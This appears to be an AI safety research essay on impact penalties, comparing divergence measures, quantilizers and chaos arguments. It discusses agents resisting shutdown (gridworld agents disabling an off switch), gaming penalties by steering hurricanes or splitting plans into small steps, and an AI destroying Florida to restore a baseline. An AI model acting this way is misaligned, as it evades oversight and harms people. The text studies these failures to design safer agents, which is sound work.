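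If a loss is never negative, its average under P is also at most k times its average under Q. The tightest limit on max-divergence that allows B would let the average loss rise by at most 1.0, compared with 17 for chi-squared, 43 for KL(P‖Q) and 500 for total variation. W1 gave a tighter bound of 0.5, but only with the losses as its ground distance. Heavy tails don't weaken the max-divergence guarantee as long as the baseline average is finite. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the average loss for the power law discussed earlier could rise by millions with KL divergence, but by only about 0.05 with max-divergence.

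### The same bound in differential privacy

Differential privacy already uses max-divergence to limit what statistics from a database can reveal about any one person in it. The publisher must add enough random noise that the distribution of published results is nearly the same whether or not that person's record is included. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that the standard definition is exactly a limit on max-divergence in both directions. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the same equivalence.

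Mironov explains the guarantee using the example of a person who is thinking of withholding her record because she fears the consequences. Whichever results she considers bad, taking part changes the chance of a bad result by at most a fixed factor. A limit on max-divergence would give people living near an AI agent a similar assurance about whichever outcomes they consider bad, and the designer would not need to know which those are.

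Privacy limits also add up, even when each release of data depends on earlier ones, so a publisher can set a total limit and use it up gradually. Limits on agents add up in the same way. If 100 agents act in turn and each stays within 0.01 nats of what would have happened without it, together they can make no event more than 2.7 times as likely. The chance of catastrophe in the example could then rise from 0.0001 to 0.00027. With a total variation limit of 0.001 each, 100 agents could raise it to about 10%.

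### Orders between KL and max-divergence

Rényi divergence runs from KL divergence at order 1 to max-divergence at infinite order. For an order α in between, the formula is:

D_α(P‖Q) = log( Σ P(x) ( P(x)/Q(x) )ᵅ⁻¹ ) / (α − 1)

A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios, so in the example the score rises much faster for A than for B.

| Order | Action A | Action B | A's score ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
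| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.0014 | 0.0122 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | 0.0274 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.0464 | 0.0457 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 2.30 | 0.41 | 5.7 |

A overtakes B just below order 3, but the crossover point depends on how rare the catastrophe is. If its probability instead rose from one in a million to ten in a million, A would not overtake B until almost order 6. A designer who picks a finite order is therefore guessing at the rarity of the events that matter.

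The guarantee at finite orders also weakens for rarer events. Mironov shows that if an event has probability q under inaction, a limit of ε at order α keeps its probability under the action to at most (e^ε × q) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. With a limit of 0.1 at order 10, a one-in-a-million event can become about 4 times as likely and a one-in-a-trillion event about 17 times. The same limit on max-divergence allows a factor of about 1.1 for both.

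For common events, though, the order-2 score gives a tighter limit than max-divergence. Max-divergence alone would allow an action with A's score to turn a 10% chance into a certainty, but by the same formula, A's low order-2 score keeps that chance below 32%. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study how errors in a model affect its estimates of rare events. They call the bound from the largest ratio "much cruder" than one that uses the best order for each event. A designer could limit the scores of several orders at once.

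Every order of Rényi divergence gives the same score to an action that makes an event certain without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes within that event. The score is the logarithm of one over the event's baseline probability, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. For example, rigging the election for Alice, who already had a 60% chance of winning, scores 0.51 at every order. That is about 360 times A's score under KL divergence but less than a quarter of A's score under max-divergence.

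### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, an agent that meets a max-divergence limit on its actions. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is one tenth, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as under the base distribution and every other action becomes impossible, so the max-divergence is log 10.

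According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of using this quantilizer is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution. For a quantilizer that draws from the top hundredth, it is at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the costs are. *When to use quantilization* reports that Taylor proved no other strategy with the same limit on the probability ratio achieves a higher expected utility.

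The data-processing inequality holds at every Rényi order, so a limit on the divergence between actions also limits the divergence between their consequences, as it did for KL divergence. But the same limit protects much more when it applies to max-divergence. If a powerful agent's messages have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from a trusted assistant's, the probability of a catastrophe could rise from one in a million to 55%. If the max-divergence is 6.9 nats, that probability could rise by at most a factor of about 1,000, to one in a thousand.

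This works only if the agent acts at random. *When to use quantilization* points out that many schemes for mixing imitation with optimization choose one fixed action. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has probability zero under the base distribution, so the ratio is infinite and the hidden cost can be arbitrarily large. An impact penalty on outcomes doesn't require the agent to randomize, because outcomes are random even when the action is fixed.

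Jessica Taylor's *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016) considers an agent that maximizes its average score minus a multiple of the Rényi divergence from a base distribution. At order 1, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential of its score, so a high enough score can make almost any action likely, however rare it is in the base distribution. At infinite order, the best policy is a quantilizer. At orders in between, the best policy is intermediate and may still make some actions far more likely than the base distribution does.

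Her post also gives an example of how the guarantee can make an AI less useful. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, and its base distribution is its own imperfect imitation of a person filling in the grid. That imitation almost never produces a correct solution, so a quantilizer built on it will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless the weight on the divergence is very low. The problem is worse when the base is inaction, because useful tasks usually would not get done otherwise.

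Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If a quantilizer picks from the better half of its options twenty times in a row, it can make a particular sequence of choices about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games as a situation where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

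MIRI's other difficult case is a base distribution whose ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Suppose half of the actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. Actions drawn from the base distribution have an average hidden effect of zero, but the top tenth by visible utility might all come from the harmful half. The theorem still holds, because it limits harm but not the loss of benefits. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guaranteed minimum.

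### The price of using ratios

Max-divergence has serious drawbacks as an impact penalty on outcomes. Like KL divergence, it is infinite for any outcome that was impossible under inaction, whether that outcome is a new pathogen or a new paperclip design. It also does not account for the absolute size of a change in probability. A rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ scores 2.30, and so does a rise from 1% to 10%, which adds ten billion times as much probability. An agent would give up the same amount of useful work to avoid either rise.

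Differential privacy has a standard remedy, which is to allow a small amount of extra probability δ:

P(E) ≤ k × Q(E) + δ for every event E

If k is 1, the smallest δ that satisfies this is total variation, so the rule combines the two measures. With an allowance of one in a million, a one-in-a-trillion pathogen no longer has an infinite score. A's score barely changes, because the probability A adds is 900 times the allowance. With an allowance of 0.001, A would score zero.

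Mironov warns that we can't tell from δ what happens in the cases it allows. A person's privacy might weaken slightly, or her secret might come out completely. For an impact penalty, the worst of these cases could be the death of eight billion people, and a δ of one in a million would then permit 8,000 expected deaths. δ also doesn't help an agent whose useful results are new, since those results are meant to happen with a probability close to 1.

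Continuous outcomes can also make max-divergence infinite. Suppose a river's height follows a normal distribution and an action raises its average by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The ratio of the probability densities with and without the action grows without limit as the height increases. A formula in van Erven and Harremoës's paper gives an order-10 divergence of 0.0005 for the same change. Grouping all heights more than five standard deviations above the average into one cell would reduce the max-divergence to about 0.05.

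Adding variables causes a similar problem. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) notes that the Rényi divergence between two distributions made up of independent parts is the sum of the divergences for the parts. For the twenty billion yes-or-no variables whose chance of "yes" moves from 50% to 50.001%, KL divergence was 4 nats, but max-divergence is about 400,000. It is this large because of the event that all twenty billion variables come out "yes", which will never happen. Computing max-divergence for each variable separately and taking the largest value, as one can for total variation, gives 0.00002.

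Finally, the max-divergence depends only on the largest probability ratio. Suppose an agent takes action A and then also makes bad years ten times as likely. This gives bad years a probability of 0.999 and catastrophes 0.001, which leaves no ordinary years. The average loss rises from 10.999 to 19.99, but the max-divergence stays at log 10.

### The average loss in the worst cases

That loss of 19.99 is the highest average loss that a tenfold limit permits. It equals the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes under inaction, because the most harmful action within the limit makes those outcomes ten times as likely and rules out the rest.

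Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. An impact penalty can be based on how much an action raises CVaR above the baseline. In the worst 0.1% of outcomes under inaction, one tenth are catastrophes and the rest are bad years, so the average loss is 1,009. Action B leaves this unchanged. Under action A, all of the worst 0.1% are catastrophes, so the average rises to 10,000.

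| Worst fraction | Do nothing | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (average loss) | 2.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 110 | 20 |
| 1% | 110 | 1,009 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the last row, A doesn't raise CVaR. Catastrophes already fill the worst 0.01% of outcomes under inaction, so making them more likely can't raise the average. Once the agent has taken A, they fill the worst 0.1% too. At that fraction, an action that made the catastrophe certain would score 10,000, the same as A, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to stop at a probability of 0.001. Adding up the increases in CVaR for several fractions, including 100%, would fix this.

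CVaR also depends only on outcomes in the chosen fraction. An action that turned every ordinary year into a bad one would raise the average loss by 9, as much as A does, but leave the CVaR for the worst 0.1% at 1,009. This may be acceptable if another part of the penalty covers routine damage, but CVaR alone would let the agent cause any amount of harm short of a catastrophe without penalty.

Unlike max-divergence, CVaR requires a scale of losses. Reinforcement learning researchers have used it to make agents avoid the risk of very low reward. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing risk doesn't discourage an agent from damaging its environment if the reward leaves that damage out. The loss therefore has to include side effects.

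CVaR requires less knowledge of losses than W1 does, since only losses near the worst cases affect it much. When the cautious designer set the loss in a bad year at 200 instead of 10, W1 ranked B above A. With the same mistake, the CVaR for the worst 0.1% is still 10,000 for A, and it is 1,180 for both inaction and B.

### Weighting the tail of a distance

Another approach measures all outcomes but gives more weight to extreme ones. Weather forecasters do this to judge how well a model predicts floods or storms. They often use the continuous ranked probability score, which on average penalizes a forecast by the area under the squared gap between its cumulative probabilities and the true ones. A threshold-weighted version multiplies the squared gap at each rainfall level by a weight, so a forecaster can count only the gaps above some amount of rain.

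The energy distance is twice the same area, so it can be weighted in the same way. If only losses above 100 count, A's score stays at 0.016 and B's falls from 0.05 to zero. But squaring the gap still gives small changes in probability very little weight. Without squaring, the measure becomes a tail-weighted W1, under which A scores 8.9 and B scores zero. This is equivalent to W1 with a ground distance that treats all losses below 100 as equal, the reverse of a cap.

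Both versions require someone to choose the threshold. The Anderson–Darling test, which statisticians use to check whether data fit a distribution, has a weight that adapts to the baseline. Applying it here means dividing the squared gap at each level of loss by q(1 − q), where q is the baseline probability of exceeding that level. The area under the result is 81 for A and 0.28 for B. But the weight becomes infinite at any level of loss that is impossible under inaction, so the problem of new outcomes returns.

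The measure has to depend on how often catastrophes happen as well as on the shapes of the two tails. A catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000 under both P and Q, so a measure that compared only how bad catastrophes are would give A a score of zero.

### Penalizing only changes for the worse

Suppose one action doubles the baseline chance of catastrophe, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and another reduces it to zero. The probability of an ordinary year falls by 0.0001 under the first action and rises by 0.0001 under the second.

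| Measure | Doubling the chance | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| W1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Max-divergence | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| Increase in CVaR (worst 0.1%) | 999 | 0 |

Total variation, W1 and chi-squared penalize preventing the catastrophe as much as doubling its chance, and KL divergence penalizes prevention more than twice as heavily as doubling the chance. Max-divergence gives prevention almost no penalty, but only because prevention adds a tiny amount of probability to an outcome that was already common. It would still penalize making a rare good outcome ten times as likely. Only the increase in CVaR distinguishes changes for the better from changes for the worse, because the designer has supplied the losses.

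Other measures can be made one-sided in a similar way. For example, W1 could count only probability that moves towards higher losses. In *Optimal payoff under Bregman-Wasserstein divergence constraints*, Pesenti, Vanduffel and colleagues (2024) study an investor whose payoff must stay close to a benchmark. They measure the deviation with an asymmetric variant of the Wasserstein distance that can penalize gains over the benchmark differently from shortfalls.

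Relative reachability is also one-sided. It uses what Krakovna and colleagues call a truncated difference, so gains in reaching some states can't offset losses in reaching others. A penalty on the increase in CVaR does allow one harm to offset another. An agent that removed a 0.0001 chance of a deadly earthquake and added a 0.0001 chance of an equally deadly epidemic would get a penalty of zero. Computing CVaR separately for each kind of harm would prevent such trades, as long as the designer had listed the kinds.

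One argument for penalizing improvements too is that an agent able to make large improvements may have gained a lot of power. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent would be switched off before reaching its goal unless it disabled the switch. With inaction as the baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in reachability or attainable utility, but not when it also counted increases. This did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place but did not end the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing increases can discourage changes people want.

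For a penalty on catastrophes, the one-sided version seems better. An agent that could easily reduce the chance of disaster should not be penalized for doing so, and a designer worried about off switches can add a disabled switch to the list of losses. But adding to the list works only for forms of power that the designer has thought of, and a two-sided measure can detect some of the others.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

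CVaR and the tail-weighted distances do not specify how to scale losses. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two fixed points. The first is their baseline value, the expected value of the world without the agent. A robot that breaks a single vase brings the outcome below this baseline, so defining catastrophe requires a second, much lower point.

They reject the worst possible value because it describes a capable agent that is trying to do harm. The usual concern about AI is that it would cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing something else. They compare this with people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much less so than deliberately torturing them.

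Their second point is the "orthogonal value", the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a sequence of states that is independent of human preferences and comes from the distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is η-catastrophic when

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

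At η = 0, performance is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1, the agent has eliminated the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary state of the world.

They illustrate this with a player of the computer game Minecraft who has spent a long time building a city and then brings in an AI to help. A very short program might fill every cell of the game's world with a random block, or fill them all with air, and either would destroy the city. But neither program is likely to build a city that the player would find worse than no city, such as one made of giant spiders for a player with a phobia of them. The orthogonal value is therefore catastrophic but still well above the worst case. They first tried defining it as the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but dropped that definition because it relied on assumptions about what such an agent would achieve.

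The definition applies to the average over all outcomes, so it is not very sensitive to action A. If the orthogonal value corresponds to a loss of 10,000 in the example, A covers 0.0009 of the distance from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. A is therefore only 0.0009-catastrophic, even though it increases the chance of losing everything tenfold. B covers 0.00005 of the distance, so A still ranks above B.

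An impact penalty could instead apply the same scale to single outcomes. The designer might call an outcome catastrophic if it lies at least halfway from the baseline value to the orthogonal value, and merge all outcomes into two cells, catastrophic and non-catastrophic. Max-divergence on those two cells is 2.30 for A and 0 for B. The designer has to choose only one threshold, which is much less work than specifying a full table of losses. However, an agent with only this penalty would have no reason to avoid an outcome 49% of the way to the orthogonal value.

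## Does chaotic spreading make every action look high-impact?

Action C changed which future occurred but none of the probabilities, so every divergence gives it a score of zero. That matters only if real actions are often like C. Because weather is chaotic, tiny differences in its present state grow until later states have little in common. In the familiar example, which Palmer (2024) repeats, a butterfly in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas a week later. An agent that switches a transistor also disturbs the air. If this counts as changing next year's hurricanes, every available action gets the maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer affects the agent's choices.

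Arbital warns that this problem might not show up in testing. An agent with a simple model of the world may see only a few links between its actions and everything else, and behave cautiously. A more capable version may learn that every action affects everything in its future, and a penalty that counts affected things would then stop restraining it.

### An argument about a sneeze

In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky raised this objection to Armstrong's 2012 proposal to compare the probabilities of coarse-grained worlds. In his example, somebody asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts. Seeing the answer "yes" makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then have a reason to destroy Florida, to bring the world back to its baseline.

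Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes when it chooses its answer. The sneeze may well decide whether there is a hurricane, but so may a vast number of other events that the AI can't predict. The AI therefore assigns a hurricane the same probability with or without the sneeze.

He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, so that it happens if an odd number of them do. A commenter on the later forum post *Does butterfly affect?* similarly compares chaos to checking whether the sum of a long list of numbers is odd. Changing any one number from odd to even changes the answer.

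The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose that the agent controls one event, and that *n* other events also matter. For each of these, the forecaster has a best guess that is right with probability r, independently of the rest. Changing the agent's event then shifts the probability of a hurricane by

(2r − 1)ⁿ

With 20 other events and guesses that are 90% reliable, the shift is 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115. The probability moves from 49.4% to 50.6%, or the reverse. The table shows the shift for other numbers of events and levels of knowledge.

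| Reliability of each guess | 20 other events | 100 other events | 1,000 other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.000001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| 90% | 0.0115 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| 99% | 0.67 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the only outcomes are "hurricane" and "no hurricane", the total variation equals the shift. When the shift is 0.0115, KL divergence is 0.00027 nats and max-divergence is 0.023. W1 multiplies the shift by the distance between the two outcomes. If that distance is 10,000 units, the sneeze scores 115, nearly thirteen times as much as action A. With 100 other uncertain events, it scores 0.000002. Twenty uncertain events are therefore too few to make the sneeze's W1 score small, but the weather depends on far more than a hundred.

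A commenter called wedrifid disputed Christiano's claim that the sneeze would be informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events. According to wedrifid, *any* information about each of them is enough. This is correct, since the shift is exactly zero only if at least one event is a coin toss to the forecaster. Christiano answered that the shift shrinks exponentially with the number of poorly known events, and that there is little point in distinguishing 2 to the power of minus a billion from zero. He was right for these measures. Even max-divergence, which is sensitive to small probabilities, stays small because a hurricane is a common event in this model.

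### One foreseeable chain is enough

The more serious rejoinder is wedrifid's second example. An AI again has to say whether a program halts, but this time the answer amounts to a proof of a theorem. The AI can foresee that the theorem will lead to a new understanding of physics, and then to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would reveal that the question was important. Yudkowsky said he would have used a similar example, in which the AI foresees that its answer will lead a researcher to break up with a partner.

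Unpredictable weather can't reduce the measured effect of an action on a specific event. Suppose an agent's answer raises the chance that a couple breaks up from 10% to 40%. The total variation distance between the outcome distributions with and without the answer is then at least 0.3, however many weather variables the outcomes include.

I don't think this is a fault in the divergence. A breakup that the AI can foresee is a side effect, and the penalty should include it. The rejoinder does show that solving the butterfly problem leaves a harder one, because most useful answers have some foreseeable consequences. Christiano argued only that butterfly effects were not the obstacle, and he doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that still let an AI do useful tasks.

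### The penalty depends on the forecaster

In the table, the same action can score almost nothing or the maximum, depending on how much the forecaster knows. *Does butterfly affect?* argues that a wingbeat is lost in the world's background noise, but a commenter replies that this "noise" is partly the forecaster's own ignorance. A sufficiently advanced weather predictor might find that one wingbeat changes the chance of a tornado, although it would also have to track every other wingbeat on Earth.

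Armstrong and Levinstein count the AI's limited foresight as an advantage. If the AI has trouble predicting an outcome, its probabilities for that outcome with and without the action tend to be close together. Accidental effects then score lower than deliberate ones, because the AI must be able to predict an effect to bring it about deliberately.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits how well any intelligence can predict, however capable it is, because a small uncertainty about the present soon becomes a large one. It compares this with pinball, where nobody can plan a shot that depends on more than a few bounces. It puts the limit for weather at about ten days, beyond which only statistical predictions are possible. So an agent is unlikely to reach the bottom row of the table for next year's hurricanes, but it might get close for tomorrow's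 rain.

### How a disturbance spreads over time

The XOR model has no time in it. The doubling map is a simple chaotic system that does. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Two starting points a millionth apart are about a thousandth apart after ten steps, and after twenty their positions are unrelated for practical purposes. The numbers can be pictured on a circle, so that 0.99 and 0.01 are 0.02 apart.

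Suppose the forecaster knows the state to within 0.001. If the agent does nothing, the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.301. If it acts, the state is somewhere from 0.31 to 0.311. The table shows how the two distributions change over time.

| Step | Total variation | KL(P‖Q) | Max-divergence | W1 on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.32 |
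| 9 | 0.23 | infinite | infinite | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |

At step 5, each interval is 32 times its original length. The two still don't overlap, but they are now 0.32 apart instead of 0.01. By step 10, each interval is slightly longer than the circle and wraps around it. The two distributions are then almost the same, except that each has double density on the short stretch where its interval overlaps itself. Max-divergence takes longer to shrink than the others because it depends only on the largest ratio between the two densities, which is still 2 at step 10.

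Mathematicians call this kind of spreading *mixing*, after a drop of ink that spreads evenly through a glass of water wherever it lands. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* uses mixing to separate two claims about the butterfly. If it had not flapped its wings, the tornado very probably would not have happened, because any change in the distant past "re-rolls" the weather and tornadoes are rare. But the probability of a tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps. Edward Lorenz, whose 1972 talk made the butterfly famous, said that if a flap could help cause a tornado, it could equally well help prevent one.

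A pathwise penalty depends on the first of Park's two facts, and a divergence depends on the second. The sneeze prevented the hurricane without changing the AI's probability of one, so Yudkowsky's example and Christiano's reply are compatible.

Park cautions that the doubling map is far simpler than the equations for air and water in real weather, that small errors in weather models grow into large ones at widely varying rates, and that it is notoriously hard to prove that a realistic system is chaotic.

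### Disturbances smaller than the uncertainty

In the doubling example, the agent moved the state by ten times the forecaster's uncertainty. A butterfly's effect on the atmosphere is probably far smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast. If the agent instead moves the state by 0.00001, a hundredth of the uncertainty, the two starting intervals overlap almost completely, and the total variation is 0.01.

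Chaos can never raise that figure, because each doubling applies the same function to the state with and without the action. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase total variation or KL divergence. KL divergence is infinite here only because the intervals have sharp edges. If the uncertainty followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, KL divergence would start at 0.00005 nats and never rise.

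W1 can grow, and here it rises from 0.00001 to almost 0.005 at step 9. It can't exceed the total variation times the largest possible distance, which on the circle is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the worst outcome were 10,000 units away, the same total variation would allow a W1 of up to 100, so a designer who uses W1 needs the initial disturbance to be very small compared with the uncertainty.

This answers Yudkowsky's original objection more generally than the XOR model does. Although a microscopic disturbance can grow into a large difference between two futures, the total variation between the two distributions cannot become large as a result. This protection weakens as the forecaster becomes more precise. With a hundred times the precision, the disturbance of 0.00001 would be as large as the uncertainty, and total variation would start at 1.

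### Exact states are the exception

Doubling loses information, since 0.1 and 0.6 both become 0.2. In classical physics, each exact state of an isolated system has only one possible past, so the dynamics are invertible and lose no information. Neither a step forward nor a step backward can increase total variation or KL divergence, so both stay constant. *Potential Utility of Climate Predictions* (Tippett et al.) lists the general property that invertible transformations leave KL divergence unchanged.

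We can make the doubling map invertible by storing the lost information in a second number, y, which starts anywhere between 0 and 1. At each step, we halve y and then add 0.5 if x was at least 0.5. The two starting distributions are now narrow vertical strips in the square of points (x, y). Since no two points ever merge, the strips never overlap, and total variation is 1 at every step.

After 20 steps, each strip has become about 1,050 horizontal threads spread over the whole square. Every point on one set of threads lies within about a thousandth of a unit of the other set. W1 is therefore below 0.002, although total variation is still at its maximum. Grouping the square into cells a tenth of a unit wide would also make the two distributions look almost the same. Reading only x is another kind of coarse-graining, and it gives the falling figures in the previous table.

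Armstrong and Levinstein met the same problem with their undetectable agent. An unbounded observer with access to everything might always detect the AI, however little it did, so their ideal observer sees only a random subset of the facts. Chaos can reduce the total variation or KL divergence between the outcome distributions only if we restrict the observer in some similar way or describe the world coarsely.

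### When to read the penalty

Even with coarse-graining, a score can rise before it falls. Suppose we divide the circle of the original doubling map into ten equal cells and compare the intervals that began at 0.3 and 0.31. The two intervals share a cell at each of the first three steps, so total variation is 0. From step 4 to step 8 they occupy different cells, so total variation is 1. At step 10 it is 0.023. A designer who read the penalty at step 3 or step 10 would conclude that the action had hardly any impact, while one who read it at step 5 would conclude that the impact was large.

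In the 2012 exchange, Christiano described a version that measures impact only over the next hour. The AI sits in an insulated box and writes its answer to a single register. Somebody destroys the rest of the box after thirty minutes, and nobody reads the answer until the hour is over. The AI's influence on the outside world during that hour should be small and unpredictable. Yudkowsky asked whether the safety came from the impact measure or just from giving the AI no interest in anything after the hour. Christiano described the scheme as a way to formalise "stay in the box".

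Armstrong preferred to take the largest penalty at any moment, so that an agent could not avoid the penalty by seizing control of the world and putting everything back before the designer's chosen date. In the coarse-grained example, this rule would give a score of 1, which is reasonable for a disturbance that the forecaster could follow for several steps. The disturbance of 0.00001 would never score more than 0.01. Taking the maximum over time can therefore still ignore butterflies, as long as their effects start out well below the forecaster's uncertainty.

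A single late reading would also be a poor choice because some events are irreversible. Mixing removes a disturbance's effect on the distribution of weather, but not all of its effects on the world. If a foreseeable storm kills a hundred people next week, the weather a year from now may have the same distribution as before, but those people will still be dead. A late reading has to include a running total of such losses, or it would miss any damage that no longer showed in the weather.

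### Steering a hurricane

Arbital calls the most dangerous result of an already maximal penalty "chaotic permissiveness". If the agent will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, it incurs no extra penalty for sending a hurricane where it wants or destroying a target with lightning.

Suppose the hurricane is equally likely to strike any of 100 stretches of coast, one of which contains a city. The loss would be 10,000 in the city and 10 anywhere else. An unpredictable disturbance moves the hurricane but leaves every probability at 0.01. A weak attempt at steering doubles the city's chance of being hit to 0.02 and reduces the other chances equally. Complete control sends the hurricane to the city for certain.

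| Measure | Unpredictable disturbance | City's chance doubled | City hit for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise: chance that two independent futures differ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0 | 0.004 | 4.6 |
| Max-divergence | 0 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| W1, with distance measured by loss | 0 | 100 | 9,890 |

The pathwise penalty is 0.99 whatever the agent does with the hurricane, so it doesn't discourage the agent from aiming the hurricane at the city. All four divergences distinguish complete control from a butterfly's influence. They differ on the weak attempt, for which total variation and KL divergence are small even though it doubles the city's risk.

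Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the same contrast with Krakovna. He said a butterfly that changes next year's weather probably shouldn't count as a side effect, while a hurricane deliberately sent to an important city should. He asked how the two differ except that people care more about one of them. One difference that doesn't depend on what people care about is that the deliberate hurricane changes the forecast and the butterfly doesn't. But sending the hurricane to an empty beach would change the forecast just as much. Total variation, KL divergence and max-divergence would give the beach and the city the same scores. Only W1 would score the two hurricanes differently, and someone would have to supply the ground distance it uses.

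These measures depend on whether an effect is foreseeable, not on whether the agent intends it. The breakfast that Armstrong and Levinstein's agent makes for the capricious voter has no measurable impact if nobody can tell how apricots will affect the vote. Suppose instead that the agent had studied this voter and knew that apricots would raise the chance of a vote for Alice from 50% to 90%, and that this vote would decide the election. The same breakfast would then have a total variation of 0.4, even if the agent served apricots only because it had run out of biscuits.

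An agent might try to avoid the penalty by steering the weather a little at a time. According to AI Impacts, weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but controlling it would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainties grew. A penalty might compare each day's action with stopping that day. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the expected daily scores add up to at least the score for the whole plan. If thirty daily adjustments send the hurricane to the city for certain, their expected scores average at least 0.033. A penalty that adds up the daily scores would detect the plan, but one that ignores every score below 0.05 could miss it.

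Chaotic permissiveness returns if the forecaster can predict exactly where the hurricane will land, both if the agent does nothing and after each possible twitch. Almost any action would move the hurricane to another stretch of coast and so have a total variation of 1, the same as aiming it at the city. W1 based on loss would still rank the options sensibly, since moving the hurricane between two empty beaches would score 0 and moving it from a beach to the city would score 9,990.

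### Poison with unknown victims

Whether Arbital's objection about the poison succeeds depends on which outcomes the penalty compares.

If an agent releases a poison in a city of a million people that raises each resident's chance of dying this year from 0.8% to 0.9%, about 1,000 more people will die. Nobody can predict who the victims will be. If the penalty is the largest total variation calculated for any single resident, the score is only 0.001.

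The result is very different if the penalty is computed from the total number of deaths. Without the poison, the total would be about 8,000, typically varying by about 90 in either direction. With the poison, it would be about 9,000, so the two distributions hardly overlap and total variation is almost 1. W1, with distance measured in deaths, is 1,000. A designer who computes total variation separately for each variable, to keep billions of variables manageable, therefore has to include totals as well as individuals.

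Like action A, a weaker poison is harmful but hard to detect using total variation. If it causes only 10 extra deaths on average, total variation for the annual death total is about 0.045, because ordinary variation hides most of the change. W1 is 10, whatever the size of the ordinary variation. In a country with a hundred cities like this one, the same 10 deaths would give a total variation of only about 0.0045 for the national total, but W1 would still be 10.

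The objection therefore holds against a penalty that compares only what happens to identified people. It holds partly against total variation, and it fails against W1 on total deaths.

### Evidence from climate science

Climate scientists regularly have to separate the climate's own chaotic variability from the effect of an outside influence, or forcing, such as a change in greenhouse gases. A different starting state affects the distribution of outcomes only temporarily, whereas a lasting change in the forcing alters the distribution towards which all starting states converge. For an impact penalty, this suggests that an agent that permanently changed the atmosphere would still have a measurable impact long after the effects of its small movements had disappeared.

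Robin, Yiou and Naveau (2017), in *Detecting changes in forced climate attractors with Wasserstein distance*, tested whether one can detect such changes in Lorenz's 1984 model, a chaotic model of atmospheric circulation with three variables. They ran it from random starting points under a fixed "winter" forcing and a fixed "summer" one, and recorded where each run ended. They compared 50 sets of winter endpoints and 50 sets of summer ones, using the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

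With only 50 runs in each set, the distances between winter and summer were almost always larger than those between two winters or two summers. Robin and colleagues also tried a Euclidean distance, which divides the space into 144,000 cells and compares the two sets' shares of runs in each cell. With 50 or 100 runs, this distance put two winters further apart than a winter and a summer. So few runs rarely land in the same cell, and the Euclidean distance ignores how far apart the cells are.

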